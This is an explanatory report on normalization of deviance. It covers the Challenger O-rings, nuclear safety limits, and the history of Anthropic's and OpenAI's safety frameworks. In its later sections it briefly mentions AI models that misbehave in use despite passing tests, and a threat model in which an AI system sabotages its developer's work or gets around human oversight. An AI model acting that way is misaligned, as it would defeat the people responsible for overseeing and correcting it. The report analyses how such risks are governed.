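# Organizational countermeasures against normalization of deviance at AI developers

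## What is normalization of deviance, and what must a remedy do to stop it?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to treat departures from its own safety standards as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain how NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger. Safety researchers have since applied it to refineries, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants, and recently to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In Vaughan's case the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, so the word "deviance" is a little misleading. They ran the tests, held the reviews and signed the forms, but the standard still moved over about four years, a gradual change that safety writers call drift.

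### The O-rings

Morton Thiokol built the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets under a contract that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At each joint, a primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one behind it as backup kept the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was no erosion.

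Engineers questioned the joint before the first flight. In a 1977 pressure test, it opened slightly under load, which loosened the squeeze on the rings. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement mattered much. The two groups argued over its size for years, and the "referee" test they finally agreed on was still unfinished when Challenger flew.

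Erosion first appeared on the second flight, in November 1981, when hot gas burned 0.053 inch out of a primary ring. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty, which focused the gas into a jet, and NASA later changed the putty. In February 1984 gas damaged two more primary rings on a single flight. This time engineers calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held pressure. NASA's top-level review approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". In 28 months the working standard had gone from no erosion to as much as 0.090 inch, about 5% less than the most damage anyone had tested.

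Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more common. To confirm that the rings had seated, technicians pumped air between them, first at 50 pounds per square inch, later at 100 and then 200. The higher pressure made the test more reliable but also blew more holes in the putty. At the joint around the rocket's nozzle, the share of flights with ring damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure went up. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Presidential Commission that they had understood the connection.

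In January 1985 a Shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest yet. Soot got past a primary ring in a joint between segments, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol said the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". After a flight that April, inspectors found a primary ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the secondary ring had begun to erode too. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight. In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on all the known damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a fix. On January 27, 1986, Thiokol engineers argued in a teleconference against launching in the cold. Challenger lifted off the next morning with its joints at 31°F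 and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven crew members.

Commissioner Robert Hotz suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had gone up as the experience of erosion went up. Mulloy agreed for the case in which the primary ring had failed to seal.

In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's accidents, Vaughan explains why each step looked reasonable to the people who took it. Some signals were mixed. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so the engineers concluded that their fix had worked. Other signals were weak because they came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Eventually erosion became routine, which made it look as if the machine was performing as predicted. As Vaughan put it in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

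### Mistake or misconduct

A more familiar explanation of such disasters is what scholars of organizations call the amoral calculator, a manager who knows the rule, weighs the cost of obeying it against the profit from breaking it, and breaks it. The official findings lean somewhat toward this explanation. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission as holding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous.

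Vaughan rejects the view that NASA's managers knowingly gambled on safety. She points out that NASA did stop flights for defects it regarded as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Nobody hid the O-ring erosion, which everyone at the agency knew about. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The physicist Richard Feynman had used the same image in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, to point out that a safe first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan and Feynman conflict less than they seem to, because Feynman was judging what the evidence supported, while Vaughan was describing what the managers sincerely believed.

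Some of the record is hard to reconcile with her account. The first erosion never came up at the top-level review for the following flight, and neither did the damage from October 1985. That December, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the erosion problem as closed, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had proposed the closure in a letter to his company's project director. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it", and testified that the request had come from Marshall. These could be acts of concealment, but it seems more likely that people were clearing an item they no longer saw as alarming. Only four months before Thiokol's request, the same organizations had presented every known case of erosion to headquarters, which they would probably not have done if they were hiding the problem.

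Which remedy can work depends on which of the two explanations is right. Penalties and dismissals may deter someone who weighs the risks and benefits of breaking a rule, but they do little to stop someone who believes that the launch is safe and the paperwork is in order. NASA used transfers and early retirements to remove the managers who had made the flawed Challenger decisions, but seventeen years after that accident it lost Columbia to another defect it had grown used to.

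### What 24 safe flights could show

Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and this record did much to persuade NASA that the vehicle was safe. It is worth working out how much it actually proved. Let *p* be the chance of losing the Shuttle on any one flight, and suppose that all flights are alike and independent of each other. The chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss is then (1 − *p*)^24. The highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is the solution of (1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05:

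*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the 95% upper bound on the chance of loss was about 11.7% per flight, or roughly one in eight or nine. To bring the bound under 1%, NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss.

Feynman found that working engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The record of 24 safe flights in a row was only weak evidence for one estimate over the other, because it was likely under both. It had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and an almost 100% chance if the managers were.

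The assumption that all flights are alike was also wrong, and it made cold launches look safer than they were. Heat had damaged the seals between booster segments on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. This damage was a partial failure, so a count of only total failures leaves out the best warning available.

NASA officials treated the erosion data as reassuring. Gas had eroded a third of the O-ring's radius, and in a test the ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because it was designed not to crack. He found the same habit among those who certified the Shuttle's main engines, so the problem was evidently not confined to one team. The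 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. The Shuttle's certifiers came to count only a blade that broke right through, and by this definition no engine had ever failed.

### Four mechanisms

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and look for each at frontier AI developers.

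Production pressure arises when schedules, revenue and competition push an organization to spend less time and money on safety work. At NASA it came partly from Congress, because the agency had to meet its launch schedule to secure each year's funding. Its most damaging effect was to reverse the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by January 1986 those who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe, and they had too few data on cold joints to do so. Barkett and colleagues believe that competition among AI developers, and between the United States and China, has caused the same reversal at those developers. Their support for this claim is thin, because they cite general works about AI races, three of the four from 2014 to 2018, and no records of actual release decisions.

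The error in the Shuttle arithmetic was to take false assurance from past success. An AI developer makes the same error when a model passes its safety tests and goes into public use without incident, and the developer counts this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. A test finds only the kinds of failure that its makers thought to look for. Each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for a stricter standard, even as the models become more capable.

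The third mechanism, structural secrecy, is Vaughan's term for the way division of labor and hierarchy keep the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it, without anyone meaning to hide it. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and was adversarial and open to all. It still failed, because the officials at the top depended on the project teams for their engineering analysis. In Vaughan's account, once a team had judged the erosion acceptable, each tier built on that judgment, and the review approved the pattern it was meant to catch. Barkett and colleagues add the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had long handled small faults with informal workarounds that never reached anyone able to see their combined significance. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a red team, meaning staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, whose findings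 are filed but don't affect the release.

Oversight weakens when overseers come to depend on the organization they oversee. NASA's internal safety offices relied on the agency for their funding and authority, and they could not run their own tests. In the starker case of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees acting as FAA representatives did much of the safety analysis. The aircraft's flight software could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and two crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues regard this loss of independence as perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI, because developers write, apply and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

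### Evidence from other industries

The main survey of normalization of deviance beyond spaceflight is *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). In February 2021, the team searched four academic databases for the term and its close variants. They narrowed 147 separate results to 33 papers on safety in high-risk industries, 14 of them about healthcare. One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership, culture and a lack of negative consequences. From these themes they drew a cycle in which a shortcut saves time and does no harm, people's sense of the risk fades, and the shortcut becomes the starting point for the next one. The cycle continues until somebody gets hurt or something from outside interrupts it, such as an audit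 or a change of procedure.

Barkett and colleagues overstate the review when they cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined. Its search terms selected papers that already used the concept, so the concept was bound to appear in every sector. The method also cannot show how often drift happens or how often it ends in an accident. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They did not grade the quality of the papers. Twenty-one of the 33 relied on secondary data, and seven of the rest were case studies. Nobody has tested their model, and they say that they cannot recommend specific interventions.

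Two reported findings bear directly on remedies. First, Dillon and colleagues (2013) analyzed Shuttle missions and found that reports of anomalies fell in the years before both Shuttle accidents, probably because staff had stopped regarding familiar faults as anomalies. A falling count of reported problems can therefore be a bad sign. Second, a new protective measure can make people feel safer than they are and tempt them to skip older precautions, and any remedy against drift might have this effect.

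### How far the analogy with AI developers holds

AI developers have rough equivalents of NASA's requirements and reviews. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability (for example, at breaking into computer systems) at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards such as misuse filters, access limits or monitoring. In a launch review, the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Frameworks do not always cover internal use. The *Frontier Governance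 Framework* applies to models used only inside the company in some cases, and for those models it covers only the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Thresholds can affect what a developer does, but developers plainly face production pressure. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model that was nearing its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, which reported the slowdown, said the real test was whether it would hold under commercial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) likewise found no assurance that OpenAI or its rival Anthropic would give themselves enough time before moving on.

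It is harder to say whether developers are drifting into normalization of deviance, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only consistent with it. Safety researchers have resigned, developers have revised their frameworks, and models that do well on tests have misbehaved in use, but all this fits equally well with organizations that are learning as they go. They suggest checking what the revisions to the frameworks follow, which should be new information about safety if developers are learning, or competitors' moves if they are drifting, in which case the frameworks should also grow more permissive. They leave this comparison to future work.

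Anomalies are also harder to identify and measure in AI models. An inspector could take an O-ring out of a recovered booster and measure the missing rubber to a thousandth of an inch, but someone who sees an AI model behave strangely often can't tell whether the behavior is an anomaly or normal for that model. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger greater, because people can't correct problems they can't see, and they may be right. But it also makes claims of drift hard to refute, which should lower one's confidence in them.

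NASA had a written rule that critical systems must have a backup, and to fly without one it had to sign a waiver, a recorded permission to depart from the rule. Investigators could find that waiver afterwards. An AI developer, however, writes its own standard and can change it, after which its conduct may no longer count as a departure.

AI developers know far more about this danger than NASA did. They employ safety teams, and some publish at length on what could go wrong. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness does not help while the structure stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

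The analogy justifies borrowing remedies, even if it cannot support a diagnosis. Because people drift while complying with the rules, adding rules and compliance checks is unlikely to stop the drift by itself. A remedy has to change whatever sustains the drift. The table draws mainly on the recommendations of Barkett and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, staff assume before a release that it has ended in disaster and work out how that happened.

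| Mechanism | What has to change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Those who want to proceed must prove safety again | People outside the release schedule who can delay or halt a model |
| False assurance from past success | Earlier safe releases no longer count as proof | New safety evidence for each more capable model; a pre-mortem before release |
| Structural secrecy | Findings and objections reach the people who decide | Written answers to recorded objections, with a route upward; no-fault incident reports |
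| Weakening of independent oversight | The checker stops depending on the developer | Outside evaluators with their own funding, secure access and freedom to publish |

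## What makes a safety threshold fixed in advance hard to relax?

A threshold is fixed in advance when an organization writes down a limit, and what must happen if someone crosses it, before anyone is under pressure to do so. At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy's launch constraint on the O-rings was close to such a threshold, but he could waive it himself and always did.

When people set a safety limit years ahead, they can't tell whose launch it will delay, so they have little reason to argue for a lenient number. By the night before a launch, everyone knows the consequences of a delay, while the danger is still a matter of opinion. If NASA had agreed on a minimum temperature for the booster joints years earlier, the managers who wanted to launch Challenger would have had to show that launching below it was safe.

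Setting a limit early does little good if people can easily move it later. The threshold needs a measurable trigger, so that people can't argue about whether they have reached it, and an action that must follow. It also needs a named body with sole authority to revise it, and a waiting period before any revision takes effect. Publicity lets outsiders see the limit and any change to it, and a penalty makes a breach less attractive than compliance. Mulloy's constraint had a trigger and a required action, but no separate body to revise it.

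### Limits at a nuclear plant

Nuclear power has all of these parts, though some are stronger than others. Every US power reactor operates under technical specifications, a list of limits and tests that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves and attaches to the operating license. The limits come from the plant's safety analysis, which works out what would happen in an accident. According to an NRC training text, if that analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch in the reactor's cooling system, that becomes the limit. The plant's owner must also submit a summary of the reasons for the limits. Anyone who later wants a higher limit has to address the calculation behind the current one, and years without an incident don't change that calculation.

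The federal regulation *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (eCFR) sets layered limits for nuclear reactors. Safety limits protect the physical barriers that keep radioactivity in. Automatic systems must act early enough to correct a fault before the plant reaches a safety limit. If the plant passes one anyway, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and review the cause, and may not restart until the NRC agrees. A company that sells the reactor's electricity loses revenue while it waits.

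A limiting condition for operation applies much sooner. It is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant can run safely. The NRC explains that these conditions mostly require every redundant component of a safety system to be in working order, so that a single failure can't disable the system. If one of a plant's two emergency pumps breaks, for example, the reactor may keep running for a set period while technicians repair the pump. If the repair isn't finished in time, the operators must put the plant into a safe condition, which can mean shutting it down.

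One plant's specifications, in NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, also cover situations their writers did not foresee. Unless staff correct the fault, the unit must go immediately to hot shutdown, with the nuclear reaction stopped but the system still hot, and reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours. The repair period is an exception the regulator approved before anyone needed it, and its length does not depend on how much the owner wants the electricity when a fault occurs.

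A nuclear plant owner can change a technical specification only if the NRC amends the plant's license. Rules from 1983, explained in NRC's *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments* (1983), require public notice and define when a change involves a significant hazard. Under the current text, in FindLaw's *§ 10.50.92 Issuance of amendment*, a change involves a significant hazard if it significantly raises the probability or consequences of an accident already studied, makes a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduces a margin of safety.

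The waiting period is the weakest part. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Lists Routine Nuclear Plant License Changes for Review*, the NRC normally allows 60 days' notice but may issue an amendment sooner if it finds no significant hazard. It may act before the 30-day comment period ends if a delay would force the plant to cut power or shut down. This exception is defensible, because a paperwork delay could otherwise shut down a safe plant. But the wait can be shortest when the owner is under the most pressure, and the protection then depends almost entirely on the NRC's judgment.

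### Changes an operator may make alone

Nuclear plants change too often for a regulator to review every new valve and procedure closely. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* therefore lets an operator make a change without a license amendment only if the change leaves the technical specifications untouched and meets none of eight criteria. Four criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or of a malfunction in important equipment. Two cover changes that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover changes to the design limits of the barriers around the radioactive material, and departures from the method of analysis that originally showed the plant to be safe.

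An easy way around a limit is to keep the number and change how it is calculated. The Shuttle's engine certifiers did something similar with cracked turbine blades, and an AI developer would be doing it too if it kept a capability threshold but made the test less demanding. Nuclear rules close off this workaround by letting an operator change methods without new approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that use.

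The operator must write down why each change it makes alone needed no amendment, and must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC can therefore check the operator's judgment, but usually only after the change is in place.

Before 1999, the test under the rule was whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to delete that phrase and let operators make changes with minimal increases in risk. The new wording avoids reviews of trivial changes, but the company that wants a change makes the first judgment of what counts as "minimal".

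### How small revisions add up

Repeated small revisions can loosen a limit substantially. If a rule lets reviewers raise a limit of 100 by up to 10% of its current value at each revision, the limit can reach 100 × 1.1^*n* after *n* revisions.

| Revision | New limit | Increase over the previous limit | Increase over the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121.0 | 10% | 21% |
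| 3 | 133.1 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146.4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161.1 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 177.2 | 10% | 77% |
| 7 | 194.9 | 10% | 95% |

If each revision raises a limit by 10%, seven revisions nearly double it (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95), even though nobody has approved an increase of more than 10%. Smaller steps only slow this down. At 5% per revision, the limit passes double its original value on the 15th revision instead of the eighth.

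The simplest protection is to compare every proposal with the original limit as well as the current one. The seventh reviewer would then see that the proposed limit is 95% above the original. If any limit more than 10% above the original needed approval from a higher body, the second revision would have gone to that body. The comparison doesn't prove the new limit wrong, since the original may have been too strict, but it means reviewers must justify the total increase. When good evidence does discredit the original, the organization should adopt a new baseline openly and as a separate decision, because people will learn to ignore comparisons with a limit they know is wrong.

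The nuclear screening rule is partly exposed to this ratchet. Operators measure each change against the plant's updated safety analysis report, which includes the changes they have already made under the rule. In principle, many minimal increases could add up to a large one without any of them needing an amendment. But the technical specifications and the design limits of the barriers stay fixed until the NRC agrees to change them, so they eventually stop the process.

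### Who should be allowed to revise a limit

Research on near misses suggests a reason not to let the people who run a system revise its safety limits, even though they usually know it best. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organizations fail to learn from such events because they judge them as successes. Their participants, who included NASA staff, rated a project manager whose mission had narrowly escaped failure about as highly as one whose mission had succeeded. In another experiment, two groups saw the same data on how often equipment failed, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often.

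Even experts seem to become less cautious after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarizes a 2011 study in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

However, the wording of the story can reverse the effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as one that almost happened took more precautions. A proposal to relax a limit should therefore list the partial failures. Both "24 flights without a loss" and "hot gas got past a primary seal" were true of the Shuttle, but they would probably have led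 a reviewer to different decisions.

A second body of research is about people who stay with a failing plan because they chose it. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had participants play the financial officer of a company. Some chose which of two divisions would get extra money, while others learned that someone else had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Those who had picked a division that then did badly gave it the most money. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, and the obvious remedy is to have someone else make the later decision.

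The support for this remedy is weaker than it once looked. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated Staw's experiment with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing better, and who had chosen it made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.83). The sample gave the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the study left out a step in which Staw's responsible participants wrote a short defense of their first choice, which may have tied them more closely to it. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

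Another awkward result comes from experienced managers, who were hardly more likely to continue a project when told that they had approved its budget themselves. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested 123 employees of an engineering firm who had managerial experience. The participants imagined that the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on winning a customer who now seemed likely to buy elsewhere. They could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 on a 20% chance of recovering everything. Of the 60 participants told that they had approved the budget themselves, 30 carried on, compared with 26 of the 58 told that a predecessor had approved it.

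Feedback mattered more, at least to those responsible. Of those told they had shown good judgment, 21 of 31 carried on, compared with 9 of 29 told they had shown poor judgment. Barton and colleagues conclude that a firm may do better to keep the original managers and be blunt with them about bad results. Their experiment can't fully support this, because they also worded the choice differently for the two groups, as a possible gain for one and a possible loss for the other.

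Some evidence from real organizations points the other way. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed banks over several years and found that the banks recognized and wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. This fits the idea that newcomers find it easier to admit a mistake, although new managers also have an interest in blaming losses on their predecessors.

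These mixed results may arise because attachment to a plan matters more than having chosen it. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people responsible for a choice came to prefer it more strongly, and this preference accounted for their extra investment. People who liked the choice but had not made it reinvested just as much.

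Attachment can also spread from one person to another. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, asked some students to imagine the thoughts and feelings of a person who had backed a failing division. These students then put more money into it than students told to stay objective. Economics majors did the same after merely writing about a time they had worked with others. The three experiments had only 55, 54 and 33 participants, and two of the results were only just statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

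Requiring a second signature to relax a safety threshold may add little if the second signer belongs to the same team or stands to gain from the same launch. The body that revises the threshold should have no stake in crossing it and, ideally, should not already favor the project. Ordinary conflicts of interest are at least as strong a reason for this as the experiments on escalation of commitment, whose results are too inconsistent to justify it on their own.

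### When the limit itself is wrong

A drawback of fixed limits is that the people who set them early know the least about the danger. Barkett and colleagues note that a technology is easiest to control early on, but that people come to understand its effects only once it is in wide use. An early limit may be too strict or too lenient, or it may measure the wrong thing. People who consider a rule pointless may also look for ways around it, which leaves the organization with a bad rule and a false record of compliance.

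A carefully derived nuclear limit can still be wrong. NRC's *Issue 59* examined rules that require a reactor to shut down when equipment needed for a safe shutdown is broken. Shutting down can interrupt the feedwater that carries heat away, leaving the reactor dependent on emergency cooling. Analysts compared this risk with the risk of continuing to run until something else interrupted the feedwater. In their data, plants had lost feedwater 39 times in 66 plant-years, or about 0.6 times a year per plant. The result depended on how likely the shutdown itself was to cause such a loss, so always requiring a shutdown could in some cases increase the danger.

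Problems like this justify allowing revisions, but not making them easy. An operator who thinks a technical specification is wrong can take a new analysis to the NRC, which routinely handles such amendments. But the operator can't simply decide on a busy night that the limit no longer applies. A sensible rule would also make approval quick for tightening a limit and slow for loosening it.

It helps to decide in advance what evidence would justify a looser limit. The 39 failures in the feedwater data, for example, give a usable estimate of how often that failure happens. A short run without a disaster, such as the Shuttle's 24 flights, is much weaker evidence. An organization can also schedule a time to reconsider the limit. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) reports three experiments, one using a standard escalation task and two using a task based on poker. People who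 had planned beforehand to deliberate at a critical point were less likely to stick with a failing course. Whether this would work for a whole company is a guess, but writing a review date and the required evidence into a threshold from the start would take little effort.

It is harder to find a reviser who can withstand pressure for years. On July 1, 2026, the NRC itself proposed a broad loosening of its regulations, which Power Magazine counts as 17 measures, partly to carry out an executive order. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC announcement that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" to speed up the deployment of reactors. The agency cites decades of operating experience, which may well justify many of the changes. But the proposal is also explicitly meant to speed up construction, so outsiders will have to check whether each measure is based on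 the evidence or the schedule. They would face the same difficulty with an AI developer that loosened its own thresholds.

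## How have AI developers' thresholds and revision rules changed?

An AI developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it, so its revisions are the best evidence of how firmly it keeps to its limits. Anthropic's revisions are the most fully documented. It introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in mid-November, ends with a changelog that explains most of the changes.

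Barkett and colleagues suggested telling learning from drift by checking whether revisions follow new safety information or follow competitors' moves. Anthropic's changelog can be used to try this on one company, though Anthropic wrote the reasons itself. The table lists the main changes in both directions. Risk Reports are Anthropic's assessments of its models, published every three to six months, and the Trust is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that appoints board members.

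| Version | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Time allowed between full evaluations goes from three months to six | Looser | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough tests |
| 2.0, October 2024 | An argued case replaces tests fixed in advance | Mixed | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tighter | Such models could outpace its ability to assess risk |
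| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that help states develop weapons of mass destruction | Tighter | To clarify what calls for stronger safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | The dangers in question don't depend on them |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Company plans and conditional promises replace the pledge to pause | Looser | One developer's pause may not make the world safer |
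| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None in the changelog |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see unredacted Risk Reports | Looser | Some information is too sensitive for a growing staff |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Tighter | It already did so |

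Most of these reasons concern what tests can measure or which dangers are realistic. Only one is about competitors, but it explains the largest change.

### A deadline missed by three days

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of model ability with the safeguards they required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. To keep that promise, it had to test often enough to detect when a model was approaching that level. The policy therefore required a full evaluation at least every three months, or sooner if a model's effective compute (a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency) grew fast enough.

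In its log of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits to four shortfalls in the first year. One set of evaluations finished three days late. Anthropic said the delay had produced better tests, and it doubled the allowed interval from three months to six, although the overrun was only about 3% of the old limit.

Two of the other shortfalls also ended with a change to the rules. Anthropic had replaced some placeholder tests of model autonomy without first amending the policy, as the policy arguably required, and it then rewrote the ambiguous passage. The policy had also defined a safe distance below a threshold as a sixfold gap in effective compute, but Anthropic's tests in another area could not show that a model was that far below. The new version dropped the figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to support it. Anthropic kept the standard and changed its practice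 only in the last case, where some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. The company began tracking such gaps.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it was probably right. Avoiding a hasty evaluation was surely worth a three-day delay. But the sequence resembles the early history of the O-rings, when engineers found a deviation, judged it harmless and widened the limit to include it. A short, recorded extension would have covered the three-day delay. Doubling the interval needed a separate justification. Anthropic's was that quarterly deadlines led to shallow testing, which would have been just as good a reason if it had met every deadline.

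### From fixed tests to an argued case

The same revision changed how Anthropic decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Previously, the policy specified the evaluations in advance. Under version 2.0, staff instead had to make an affirmative case that the model was still far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

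Requiring an argued case instead of a fixed test puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as NASA's reviews once did. It also avoids relying on a test that becomes outdated as models change. The drawback is that deciding whether a threshold has been reached becomes a matter of judgment. An outsider can ask whether a model passed a fixed test, but has to assess the whole of an argued case, often without seeing all the evidence.

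In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic took the stricter course and published the first of the sabotage risk reports it had already promised for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

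In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. That may be true, but the promise was a useful protection because it made the company settle its tests before it knew which release they would delay.

### Insiders and the security standard

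On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised a footnote about which attackers its next security standard did not have to stop. The standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, including those acting alone.

The standard was meant to address two dangers, and Anthropic gave an argument for each. The first was that many people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats all of the model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than one of the few employees able to steal the model. The second was that an AI system would sabotage the company's work from within, which requires no theft.

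These are real arguments about the threat, and neither mentions a rival or a deadline. The timing still raises a question, because eight days after the change Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the standard. A company about to apply a requirement might examine it more closely and find honest mistakes, or it might find the requirement inconvenient. An outsider can't tell which happened from the date alone. A waiting period would have removed the question, because the change could not have taken effect in time for that release.

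### The end of the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 24, 2026, replaced the policy's whole structure with two columns. One lists measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and the other lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

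The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is widest at the highest threshold, where AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no malicious employee, not even the chief executive or others with the most access, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation covers the insiders whom Anthropic removed from its own security standard in 2025, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it. Its own plans at this threshold include ambitious research projects on security, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of how its models behave.

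Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

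The old pledge was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers did not accept similar limits. Anthropic removed the pledge in February, before that situation arose.

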